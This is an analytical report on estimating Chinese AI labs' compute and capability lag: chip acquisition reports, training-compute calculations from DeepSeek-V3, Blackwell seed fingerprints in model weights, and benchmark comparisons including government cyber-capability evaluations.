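To run all of the servers in Thailand, the firm would have needed a large share of the country's data-centre power, most of which other customers were presumably using. Nikkei Asia's *Malaysia's data center boom* classes any site of 100 megawatts or more as "hyperscale", and a new one would be hard to miss in satellite images. The firm was therefore probably not running all of the servers in Thailand. This doesn't prove that they went to China, because some could have been in storage, in another country, or waiting for a building.

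### Moonshot in Thailand and at home

A smaller cluster in Thailand would easily pass the same test. Infobae's *El laboratorio chino Moonshot buscó alquilar en Europa chips de Nvidia* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X in July 2026 that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and was using them in Thailand, probably for training. UA.News' *Moonshot AI sought Nvidia Blackwell access in Europe* describes the claim as one of remote access. The difference matters because renting was generally legal at the time, while servers owned by a Chinese company would have needed a licence.

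Moonshot did not comment. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that China's embassy called the accusations unfounded. Kratsios could see intelligence that outsiders can't, but he was also defending US policy, and his "probably" suggests that the government knew more about the servers than about what Moonshot ran on them. Neither news account gives the number of chips, so outsiders can't include them in a count.

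Four anonymous sources told CNBC that Moonshot had discussed renting Blackwell chips in Europe, in clusters of 8,000 or more. A cluster of 8,000 would equal about 20,000 H100e and need less than 30 megawatts. Two sources said Moonshot wanted the chips mainly to serve users, and another said it was also interested in training. None said that it had signed a deal, so their accounts are evidence only of demand.

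In November 2026 Bloomberg reported on Chinese financing filings that place Nvidia chips inside China. According to The Standard's *China's Moonshot AI rents Nvidia advanced chips in 432m yuan contracts*, Moonshot signed 432-million-yuan contracts in August to rent 32 Supermicro servers with B300s. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia’s China Spy Fallout Deepens* adds that, according to the filings, the servers were in China. It also describes a deal with Supermicro, but in Grunewald's account of the filings, a drone distributor owns the servers and a subsidiary of an online liquor retailer sold them.

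Moonshot disputes the accuracy of the documents, which no longer mentioned the company after Bloomberg asked it for comment. Someone may have corrected a mistake or hidden an embarrassing fact, and outsiders can't tell which. If accurate, the original filings are unusually specific evidence because they connect a named lab with a chip type, a quantity and a country, but they don't show whether Moonshot used the servers for training or inference.

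At the usual eight chips per server, Moonshot would have rented only 256 B300s, or roughly 640 H100e. The contract's stated value comes to 13.5 million yuan per server, about $2 million, which Bloomberg put at roughly 350% above the going American rate. That is about $100,000 per H100e, nearly six times the price in the Supermicro case. Smuggled B300s may have become very scarce by August 2026, or the stated value may cover more than the hardware, such as years of power and maintenance. An analyst who divided the value of such a contract by an ordinary server price would overestimate the number of chips more than fourfold.

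## What technical papers reveal about training

Technical papers describe training runs that a lab has finished, while leases, permits and cooling units indicate how much computing it could use. Some papers give enough detail for an outsider to calculate the run's size. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) is especially useful because it gives the size of the model, the amount of text, the type and number of chips, and the hours they ran.

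### Two ways to calculate training compute

Analysts can start from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Active parameters are the ones the model uses for any one token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active for each token, because most of them sit in separate blocks called experts and each token passes through only a few experts. Training tokens are all the pieces of text the model processes during training.

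The 6 comes from three rounds of arithmetic. For each token, the chips multiply by every active parameter once to make a prediction, then do two more multiplications per parameter to work out how to correct the model. Every multiplication comes with an addition, which makes six operations per parameter. For DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The true total was somewhat higher, because the formula leaves out the calculations that relate each token to earlier ones. Using all 671 billion parameters would be a much bigger mistake, giving 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is about 18 times too high.

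The other calculation starts from the hardware. DeepSeek reports chips and time together as GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for an hour), so the formula becomes:

training compute = GPU-hours × 3,600 seconds × peak speed × arithmetic utilization

DeepSeek reports using 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s, including 2.664 million for training on the 14.8 trillion tokens. The H800's dense 16-bit peak is about 0.99 × 10^15 FLOP per second, so at full speed the chips would have performed 9.5 × 10^24 operations in those 2.664 million hours. Training on the tokens took an estimated 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which implies a utilization of 35%, or 33% counting all 2.788 million hours.

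The 35% utilization figure is measured against the H800's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek ran most of its multiplications in 8-bit arithmetic, for which the chip's peak is twice as high, so utilization measured against that peak was 17%. An analyst who applied 35% to the 8-bit peak would predict 1.3 million GPU-hours, half of what DeepSeek reported.

### What the match proves

The two calculations are not fully independent, because the analyst derives the utilization by assuming that both give the same total. The only check is whether that utilization is plausible. DeepSeek's figures imply a third of the 16-bit peak, which is plausible because large training runs usually achieve roughly that much.

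This check would catch a claim that was far too low, but not a moderate understatement. Even at 100% of the 8-bit peak, the run needed about 460,000 GPU-hours, so a lab that claimed 300,000 would have misreported something. ChinaTalk suspects that Chinese labs underreport, so it raises DeepSeek's GPU-hours by half in its own calculations. The implied utilization would then be about 23%, which is low but quite possible. ChinaTalk bases the adjustment on the labs' incentives, without separate evidence of missing hours.

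DeepSeek published the model, so anyone can count its parameters, but outsiders have to take the company's word for the number of training tokens. The paper's other figures are consistent with each other, though invented figures could be too. At 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, training on 14.8 trillion tokens would take 2.664 million GPU-hours, or about 54 days on 2,048 chips, which fits the "less than two months" that DeepSeek reports.

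According to CSIS, researchers at American universities have reproduced some of the results in DeepSeek's papers. This is good evidence that the company's methods work and save compute, though it doesn't confirm how many hours the full training run took.

### The $5.6 million run and the company's chips

The best-known number in the paper is a cost, which DeepSeek calculated by assuming that an H800 rents for $2 an hour:

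| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training (tuning the model's answers) | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $5.6 million total is roughly what a customer would have paid to rent chips for V3's training run. That price covers a share of the hardware and electricity, but buying the cluster would have cost more. DeepSeek says the total leaves out earlier research and test runs, some of which the paper describes. To check that 8-bit training worked, for example, DeepSeek trained models at two smaller scales on about 1 trillion tokens and compared them with 16-bit versions. The total also has no line for wages or for training the separate reasoning model that DeepSeek used to improve V3's answers.

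CSIS wrote that the $5.6 million also excludes post-training, but the table includes 5,000 hours of it. CSIS is right that DeepSeek was open about what it had left out. CSIS also quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, who calls the cost of a final run "a very unhelpful way to estimate actual cost". He thinks the hours are useful for judging how efficiently a lab trains.

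Estimates for the whole company are far larger than the figures for the V3 run. SemiAnalysis's count of 50,000 H100-generation chips is equivalent to about 24,500 H100s, and another 10,000 A100s bring the total to 27,700. SemiAnalysis also estimates that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, spent $1.63 billion on servers, almost 300 times that run's published cost. That averages about $27,000 per chip, so the 2,048 chips used for V3 would have cost about $56 million to buy.

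The two sets of figures are compatible. V3's cluster was about 7% of the estimated fleet, and the run used about 1% of the GPU-hours the fleet could supply in a year. The remaining capacity could go to experiments, other models, users and High-Flyer's trading. But the paper is no evidence for the 50,000 figure, because it shows only that DeepSeek had access to at least 2,048 chips. The A100 figure has better support, because it matches separate reporting on High-Flyer's purchases.

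In December 2025 The Information, also citing unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek was developing a model on Blackwell chips smuggled into China, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025). The Information put the number at about 2,000 chips, or roughly 5,000 H100e, which would add 18% to SemiAnalysis's total. Nvidia called the smuggling claims "far-fetched" (Alleyne, *Nvidia Calls DeepSeek Smuggling Claims 'Far-Fetched'*, 2025).

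### Clues in papers and code

Analysts can also check a lab's account of its chips against technical details it would be less likely to fake, and the V3 paper has many. The chips in each server exchanged data at 160 gigabytes per second, but the network between servers carried only 50. Without special measures, communication would have taken about as long as the arithmetic. DeepSeek therefore sent each token to at most four servers and reserved 20 of each chip's processing units for moving data. An H100-generation chip has 132 of these units, so about 15% of them did no model arithmetic.

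That sacrifice supports Ben Thompson's point that DeepSeek's methods suit the H800's slow links, though H100s in separate servers also depend on a network. DeepSeek also found that the H800 rounds its 8-bit sums too coarsely, with errors of nearly 2% in one test. Finding this problem and describing a workaround suggests DeepSeek had long experience with the hardware, though the H100 has nearly the same arithmetic circuits and probably has the same problem.

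Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, tried to identify chips from code. They studied Hunyuan-Large, a language model that Tencent released in November 2024. Tencent's own notes said that it had trained the model on H20s. The researchers then asked how much they could have worked out if Tencent had kept quiet:

| Clue in the training code | What it rules out | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
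| Nvidia's library for communication between chips | AMD chips | All Nvidia chips |
| The bfloat16 number format | Nvidia chips older than the A100's generation | The A100's generation and later |
| Direct memory transfers between chips over a data-centre network | Gaming chips | Data-centre chips such as the A100, H100 and H20 |

Outside analysts could tell from the code that Tencent used a modern Nvidia data-centre chip, but not whether it was an H20, which Tencent could buy legally, or an H100, which it could not. Tencent had also closely tuned the network settings, which cloud companies rarely let customers adjust, so it probably used its own machines.

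The study also reports that Tencent researchers used A100s for an image model and eight H100s for a video-game model. Neither use proves an export violation, since Tencent could have bought the A100s before October 2022, and eight H100s make up a single server, which it could have rented abroad.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that hardware controls are futile, partly because Tencent trained a strong model on H20s. They say an H20 has 75% of an H100's performance, but its peak arithmetic throughput is only 15% of an H100's, so Tencent's model is weaker evidence against the controls than they claim.

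Code can also suggest that a lab used Chinese chips. Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, searched for software names such as Huawei's MindSpore and CANN, and Moore Threads' MUSA. A mention of this software is only a hint that a model was trained on Chinese chips, because a lab can train a model on Nvidia chips and then prepare it to run on Huawei's.

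### The Blackwell fingerprints

Will DePue's claim about Blackwell chips, which he posted on X, also rests on a report that his research group, Unemployment Labs, published on 12 November 2026. The report covers six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had released since April. Kasanmascheff explains the method in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*.

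Before training starts, software fills the model with random-looking numbers generated from a seed, a starting number that always gives the same sequence. The chip splits this job among many workers, and the number of workers depends on how many processing units the chip has. In DePue's simplified example, one of 48 workers fills positions 1, 49 and 97 in the model. With 40 workers, the same numbers would land in positions 1, 41 and 81.

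The positions therefore reveal the number of processing units. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* lists 132 for Hopper (the H100's generation), 148 for the Blackwell B200 and B300, and 152 for the GB200 and GB300.

Training changes most of the starting numbers, but some survive, such as those for symbols that never appeared in the training text. *SeedPrints*, a separate paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, supports this premise. It found that traces of the seed remain detectable throughout training, though it did not cover hardware.

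DePue tested his strongest cases on real chips. A B300 exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of numbers in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and an H100 reproduced none. For the older DeepSeek-V3, the H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values and the B300 failed, according to *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), on the Russian site iXBT. A rented GB200 matched all 13 surviving rows that DePue tested in Moonshot's Kimi K3.

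DePue's six results are very unlikely to be due to chance. He searched about six trillion combinations of seed and chip layout, and calculated that the best accidental match would be about 8 standard deviations above random variation. His weakest result was 49 standard deviations above it. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models he checked whose developers had named their chips.

The only alternative to a Blackwell chip that DePue identified is AMD's MI300X, which has 304 processing units and produces the same layout when only 148 or 152 of them are active. He ruled it out for V4-Flash using 377 values that the two companies' chips calculate differently. Nvidia's results matched 363 of them and AMD's matched none. He couldn't run this check on the other five models, but a lab using AMD chips would have had to set them up in a very odd way to produce the same layout. The US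 also restricts exports of that AMD hardware to China, according to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*.

The fingerprint shows which kind of chip generated the model's starting numbers. The lab could have trained the model on a different chip, and DePue's report says the evidence "supports, without proving" training on Blackwell. The report's headline claim, which Claburn quotes in *Chinese AI labs are training models on Nvidia's Blackwell despite export controls*, is stronger, saying that the labs "are using that hardware to create their AI models". The evidence supports only the cautious version, but training on Blackwell is still the most likely explanation, because a lab that had Blackwell chips would have little reason to use them for a brief preparatory step and then do months of work on slower ones.

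Ríos and colleagues cite reports that DeepSeek trained V4 on a mix of Nvidia and Huawei chips, and the model's fingerprint is consistent with that. Models can also inherit fingerprints from the models they were built from. Moonshot built Kimi K3.1-Pro from K3, so the six models represent at most five full training runs.

The fingerprint also doesn't show where the chips were or who owned them. A model trained on rented chips in Malaysia would look the same as one trained on smuggled chips in Shanghai. The method can't distinguish between Hopper chips either, because the H800, H100 and H200 share a fingerprint, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*. DePue's result for DeepSeek-V3 therefore confirms the chip generation that DeepSeek named but doesn't rule out H100s, which were banned.

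### From a fingerprint to a chip count

DePue's report also estimates how many chips the labs used: 1,000 to 1,500 for V4-Flash, 3,000 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 4,500 for Kimi K3, and about 12,000 for the five largest runs together. He based these numbers on training compute, not on the fingerprints. He calculated the compute from each model's size and the amount of data, then divided it by what one chip could do in an assumed number of weeks. For V4-Flash, he assumed six to eight weeks at 35% of rated speed.

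DeepSeek published the number of chips it used to train DeepSeek-V3, so the method can be checked against it. Performing 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP in six to eight weeks would take between 2,000 and 2,600 H800s running at 35% of their 16-bit peak. DeepSeek used 2,048. With the 8-bit peak, the same calculation gives only 1,000 to 1,300. The method works well if the analyst guesses the duration and effective speed correctly, but otherwise it can easily be off by a factor of two. DePue's full range for V4-Flash is much wider, from 250 to 4,500 chips, and The Vanguard reports that he and his colleagues are not confident in their counts.

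If the total of 12,000 is right, it equals about 30,000 H100e, or 1% of ChinaTalk's count of all the compute available to China, and is a third of the number of Blackwell chips that ByteDance planned to use in Malaysia. The finding is therefore important evidence about which chips leading labs can get, but it hardly changes estimates of China's total compute.

The report prices the clusters for V4-Pro and Kimi K3 at $200 million to $300 million each, based on about $70,000 per chip. This is the cost of buying the hardware, so comparing it with V3's $5.6 million in rent would greatly exaggerate the rise in training costs.

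Outside checking has been limited. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, a Vietnamese account, quotes DePue as saying that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked the results, but he did not name them. By 14 November, his public files covered only five sets of model parameters, omitting V4-Pro and K3.1-Pro. No outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips by then. The Vanguard found no comment from the four Chinese companies. Nvidia's "far-fetched" comment was a reply to The Information's report eleven months earlier, before V4 came out.

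The same search found no Blackwell traces in the newest models it covered from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun, which all matched Hopper. Those labs may still have Blackwell chips and use them for other work.

### How much labs still disclose

Ríos and colleagues, at the model-sharing site Hugging Face and the Centre for European Policy Studies, took the 4,000 most downloaded models as of early May 2026 and searched each one's description page, code and paper for signs of the chips used to train it. They found none for more than 40% of the models. For comparison, Epoch AI lists training hardware for only 38% of the closed models in its database of notable models, and some of that information doesn't come from the developers.

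The 40% is a poor guide to the leading Chinese labs, because a list of popular downloads includes many small and old models. The findings for individual labs are more useful. Zhipu was the only notable lab whose training documents mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek's model pages and technical reports did not mention training on Ascend, despite the press reports about V4. Either the press reports were wrong or DeepSeek did not disclose all the hardware it used. The search missed some disclosures that companies made only in Chinese-language announcements.

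The case of V4-Flash suggests that outsiders now learn less than they did from the V3 paper. DePue had the model's size and the amount of training data, but he had to assume how long the run lasted and how fully the chips were used. If the total GPU-hours had been published, he would not have had to guess both. Other labs still volunteer some facts about their hardware. For example, Soha reports that Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on AI chips of its own design.

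American labs are hardly more open. According to Ríos and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI have both used chips from several companies, but neither says which chips it used to train each model.

If labs disclose less, fingerprints may not supply the missing information. DePue found no usable fingerprint in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, possibly because DeepSeek used different chips or software, or because training had overwritten the starting numbers. Singh reports that DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips in 2027. A method that relies on the layouts of Nvidia and AMD chips might find nothing in V5, and outsiders would then depend on what DeepSeek chose to publish.

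### Counting papers and authors

Some analysts judge a country's or company's research strength by how many papers it publishes. CSIS notes that before the export controls, leading Chinese firms published nearly as many highly cited papers as American ones. This is reasonable evidence that China had plenty of skilled AI researchers. Paper counts are very weak evidence of computing capacity, though, because a small experiment on one server and the DeepSeek-V3 report each count as one paper.

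The most important work can also be hard to see in a national count of papers. CSIS attributes DeepSeek's main technical advances to a handful of papers, including those on V2, V3 and R1, too few to visibly change the total.

Secrecy also distorts comparisons based on published papers. According to CSIS, American companies had already discovered some of DeepSeek's methods but had not published them. Anyone counting papers would therefore credit only DeepSeek with those methods. If Chinese labs became more secretive, they would publish fewer papers even while their models improved.

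Author lists help analysts find out where a lab's researchers studied, and CSIS concludes that DeepSeek's technical team trained almost entirely in China. The length of a list also gives a rough idea of the team's size, though each lab decides whom to credit.

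## Testing released models and measuring the lag

Chips, papers and code are only indirect evidence of how capable a lab's models are. Once a model is released, analysts can measure its capabilities directly with benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems. They usually report the result as the number of months by which Chinese models trail American ones. Their figures for 2026 range from just over one month to nine months, partly because they calculate the lag in different ways.

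### Two kinds of lag

The backward-looking lag is the time since the leader's models first reached the level of the follower's current best model. The forward-looking lag is the time from the release of the leader's current best model until the follower matches it. Analysts can calculate the backward-looking lag from past test results, but they have to forecast the forward-looking one until the follower catches up.

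In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated both for Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026. The estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI estimates how hard each benchmark is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, then gives each model the score that best predicts its results. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

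K3 scored about 155.5, between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, two OpenAI models from early 2026. That makes its backward-looking lag 4.4 to 5.3 months. By the time K3 was released, Anthropic had Mythos Preview, with an estimated score of 161. If Chinese models keep improving at their past rate, they will reach 161 in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic launched Mythos Preview.

The 90% interval for that forecast is about 9 to 14 months, but this assumes Mythos Preview's score is exactly 161. scaling01's own range goes up to 166, and at Moonshot's pace of 13.8 points a year, the extra 5 points would take another four months.

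When the leader makes a big jump, the forward-looking lag grows immediately, but the backward-looking lag does not change. K3, for example, would have had the same backward-looking lag if Anthropic had never built Mythos Preview.

### How Epoch AI counts the months

Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and counts back to the last day when the leading American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. The data end in December 2025.

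Under this rule, the lag grows by a day every day until a Chinese lab releases a better model, and then it drops. It peaked at 14 months in May 2024, just before a Chinese model passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. An analyst who measured it a week later would have found a much shorter lag.

Small differences in score can also move the lag by months. In Epoch AI's data, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scores 145.3, and OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scores 146.8. Models count as equal if their scores are within one point, so o3 counts as ahead. With Qwen3-Max as the Chinese leader, the lag in mid-December 2025 was therefore eight months, measured from o3's release. If Qwen3-Max had scored half a point higher, it would have counted as o3's equal, and the lag would have been five months, measured from xAI's release of Grok 4 in July. Epoch AI's uncertainty interval for Qwen3-Max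 runs from 139.8 to 153.2, which is far too wide to settle a half-point difference.

A late November 2026 Tom's Hardware article, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, cites an Epoch AI report that put Zhipu's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. This newer figure is close to the long-run average.

Epoch AI also compares open-weight models with closed ones, whose parameters the developer keeps private. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed, so this comparison largely overlaps with the one between Chinese and American models. Since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 ECI points. Those figures look inconsistent, because 8 points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI took eight months to make that gain.

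The numbers can both be right because the leaders improve in jumps. Suppose the best closed model gains 8 points in a single release every eight months, and an open model matches it just before the next release. The gap is then 8 points almost all the time. But the lag resets to zero at each closed release, because the day before the release, the closed leader was no better than the open model. The lag then grows to eight months by the time the open model catches up, so it averages four months. Real releases are less regular, but the example shows why analysts can't convert points into months at a fixed rate.

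Epoch AI also recalculates the index as new results come in. In its earlier comparison, from autumn 2025, open models lagged by three months and o3 was 5.8 points below GPT-5. In the data through December, o3 is only 3.2 points below GPT-5.

### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the leading American models. The testers ran V4 on cloud-based H200 and B200 chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings and gave it nine benchmarks in five fields. They combined the results with a formula from educational testing:

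probability of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty of the task − ability of the model))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a given task. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, the formula gives V4 about a 7% chance.

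| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, semi-private) | 79% | 63% | no score | 46% |
| PortBench (software, private) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software, public) | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
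| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Overall ability | 1,260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

V4 ties GPT-5.5 on a mathematics contest but is far behind in cyber and abstract reasoning. CAISI gives the five fields equal weight, but mathematics has three benchmarks while cyber and abstract reasoning have one each, so each of those two benchmarks counts three times as much as a mathematics benchmark. An index that gave mathematics more weight would show a shorter lag for V4. V4's cyber score is also an estimate from a subset of the tasks.

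The eight-month lag is the age of GPT-5, which CAISI found to be about as capable as V4. Epoch AI's counting rule would give a lag of about five months for the same match, because no American model in Epoch AI's data beat GPT-5 by more than a point until Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025.

DeepSeek's own results imply a much shorter lag. CAISI interprets them as showing that V4 matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, whereas CAISI committed to its list before seeing any results. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, so its lower scores probably weren't caused by running the model badly.

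The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says CAISI probably has a political agenda. It notes that CAISI's chart shows a widening gap, while an index from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis shows a fairly steady one. CAISI does belong to a government that wants American labs to lead. But it published its scores, and anyone with enough chips can rerun the public benchmarks on V4. The two indexes also test different things, so the gap could be steady on one and growing on the other.

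### Lags in cyber ability

Testers have studied cyber attack skills more closely than most other abilities. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute found that open-weight models lagged the best closed models by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the best closed models from four months earlier. The 7-month figure comes from a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in that attack as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

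UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. DeepSeek V4 Pro also compared less well on them, doing worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not among the leading models in cyber even then.

Like most published lags, these are backward-looking. GLM-5.2 matched models from February 2026, but in April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps UK AISI had seen. The institute warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

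K3 was the next open model to come out. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives no lag in months, but finds K3 better than GLM-5.2 and well below the American leaders:

| Result | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| Steps completed in the 32-step network attack, on average | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |
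| Browser flaws, out of 41, that the model used to run code of its choice | 0 | 20 on average |

K3 achieved 60% of what the leaders did, about a sixth of it, or nothing, depending on the row. The results also depend on the number of attempts. If attempts are independent, ten tries with a one-in-ten chance each give a 65% chance of at least one success, about the same as a single try with the best American model. However, the simulated network has no defenders, and a real target might notice the failed attempts.

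The testers based K3's overall cyber score on the 41 browser flaws alone, so its confidence interval is wide. They also switched off the American models' safeguards, which normally block many such requests. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that customers therefore get less capable versions than the ones tested. The unrestricted version is the right one to test when judging what a lab can build.

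### A 3% gap and a nine-month lag

Some analysts compare scores directly instead of converting them into time. Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, put the gap between the best Chinese and American models at 3% on 5 October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on LiveBench, a collection of questions, puzzles and tasks, and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives Bloomberg Intelligence's earlier figures as 9% in May and 6% in June.

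Stanford University's AI Index found a gap of only 2.7% in March and called it "effectively closed", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. But in June David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, put the American lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

A small percentage gap in scores can correspond to a lag of several months. In December 2025, Qwen3-Max's ECI score was only 6% below that of Gemini 3 Pro, the highest-scoring American model in the data, but the lag was eight months.

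The gap also shrinks when a test becomes too easy to separate the best models. Suppose the top score on a benchmark rises from 60 to 80 in one year, then only to 83 in the next because models have already solved most of the problems. A deficit of 2.3 points, the same as on LiveBench, equals about six weeks of progress in the first year and nine months in the second. In CAISI's table, V4 and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on the mathematics contest, but GPT-5.5 was 33 points ahead on ARC-AGI-2, where models had more room to improve.

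LiveBench's ranking is less favourable to China than the 3% gap suggests. Only three of the top 15 models were Chinese, and the best of them, V4.1 Flash, ranked sixth.

By late November, Tom's Hardware was forecasting a lag of up to nine months if Chinese labs lose access to chips and to the outputs of American models. It starts from Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months for open models but doesn't show how it gets from there to nine. The forecast is therefore much weaker evidence than CAISI's estimate of eight months, which comes from test results.

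Tom's Hardware also cites the Artificial Analysis index, on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. In August, the gap had been three points, with Claude Opus 5 at 63 and both GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 at 60, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

Artificial Analysis changed its method between August and November, so the American lead may not have grown sixfold in those three months. K3.1 Pro scored 13 points lower than K3, the model it is based on. It is unlikely to be much worse than K3, so most of the drop probably comes from the new method. To find out how much of the wider gap is real, an analyst would need scores for the August models under the November method.

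The timing of releases also made the change look bigger. Bloomberg Intelligence measured the gap soon after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash, when the gap was at a low point, and Tom's Hardware wrote after Anthropic had released Fable 5.2. Measurements at those two times would differ even if labs in both countries were improving at the same pace.

### Test questions in the training data

A model can do well on a public benchmark because its training text contained the questions, a problem called contamination. V4's results seem consistent with contamination. It scored 7 points below GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, whose questions are public, but 34 points below on PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private.

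GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, scored 73% on the public test and 41% on the private one, close to V4's 74% and 44%. The more likely explanation for both gaps is that PortBench is harder and better at separating strong models from weaker ones. The scores don't rule out contamination at DeepSeek, since both companies might have trained on the public questions, but they are poor evidence that contamination helps Chinese models more than American ones.

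Private test questions are easiest to protect when the model is open. CAISI could run V4 without sending anything to DeepSeek, but testing a closed model normally means sending the questions to the developer's service. If questions leak this way, they are more likely to reach American labs, which would make the Chinese lag look too long. CAISI also notes that a few outsiders may have seen the ARC-AGI-2 questions.

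A lab can raise its scores without seeing the questions by buying training data for the skills a benchmark tests. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes this as standard practice at a remarkable number of labs, so it needn't distort comparisons between countries much. But it makes labs improve fastest on the tests that everyone watches, so a new test that no lab has prepared for is better evidence of general ability.

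### Uneven ability and the choice of index

A single lag also hides large differences between fields. K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests run by the evaluator Arena, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* cited this and K3's other results as proof that America's commanding lead had gone. scaling01 says K3 also matched Fable 5 at writing efficient code for AI chips. But K3 scored lower than the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

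Moonshot's choice of tests favoured K3's strengths. It published results on 35 benchmarks, of which 24 tested vision or agent work and none tested cybersecurity or very long texts. Even so, K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35.

K3's lag therefore depends heavily on the mix of tests in the index:

| Index | Backward-looking lag from neighbouring models | Lag from fitted trend lines |
|---|---|---|
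| Artificial Analysis | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 2.9 months |
| ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months | 6.1 months |

Agent work and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. scaling01 regards it as a measure of everyday usefulness and prefers the ECI for general ability, because Epoch AI's statistical model accounts for each benchmark's difficulty. That is a good reason to use the ECI for national comparisons, though its results still depend on which benchmarks it includes. A company choosing a coding assistant could reasonably prefer the shorter lag from the Artificial Analysis index. A government worried about hacking would do better to use the cyber results than either index.

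GLM-5.3, another Chinese model, is probably uneven like K3. Interconnects regards Zhipu's published scores as genuine but thinks the model is likely to be narrower than the leading American ones.

### Models held back from release

Every lag in this section compares released models, but labs in both countries have better models in development. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch. Counting from February would lengthen the forward-looking lag from 11 months to more than 12. scaling01 also thinks American labs test their models for safety more thoroughly before release, which could add about a month to the true lag.

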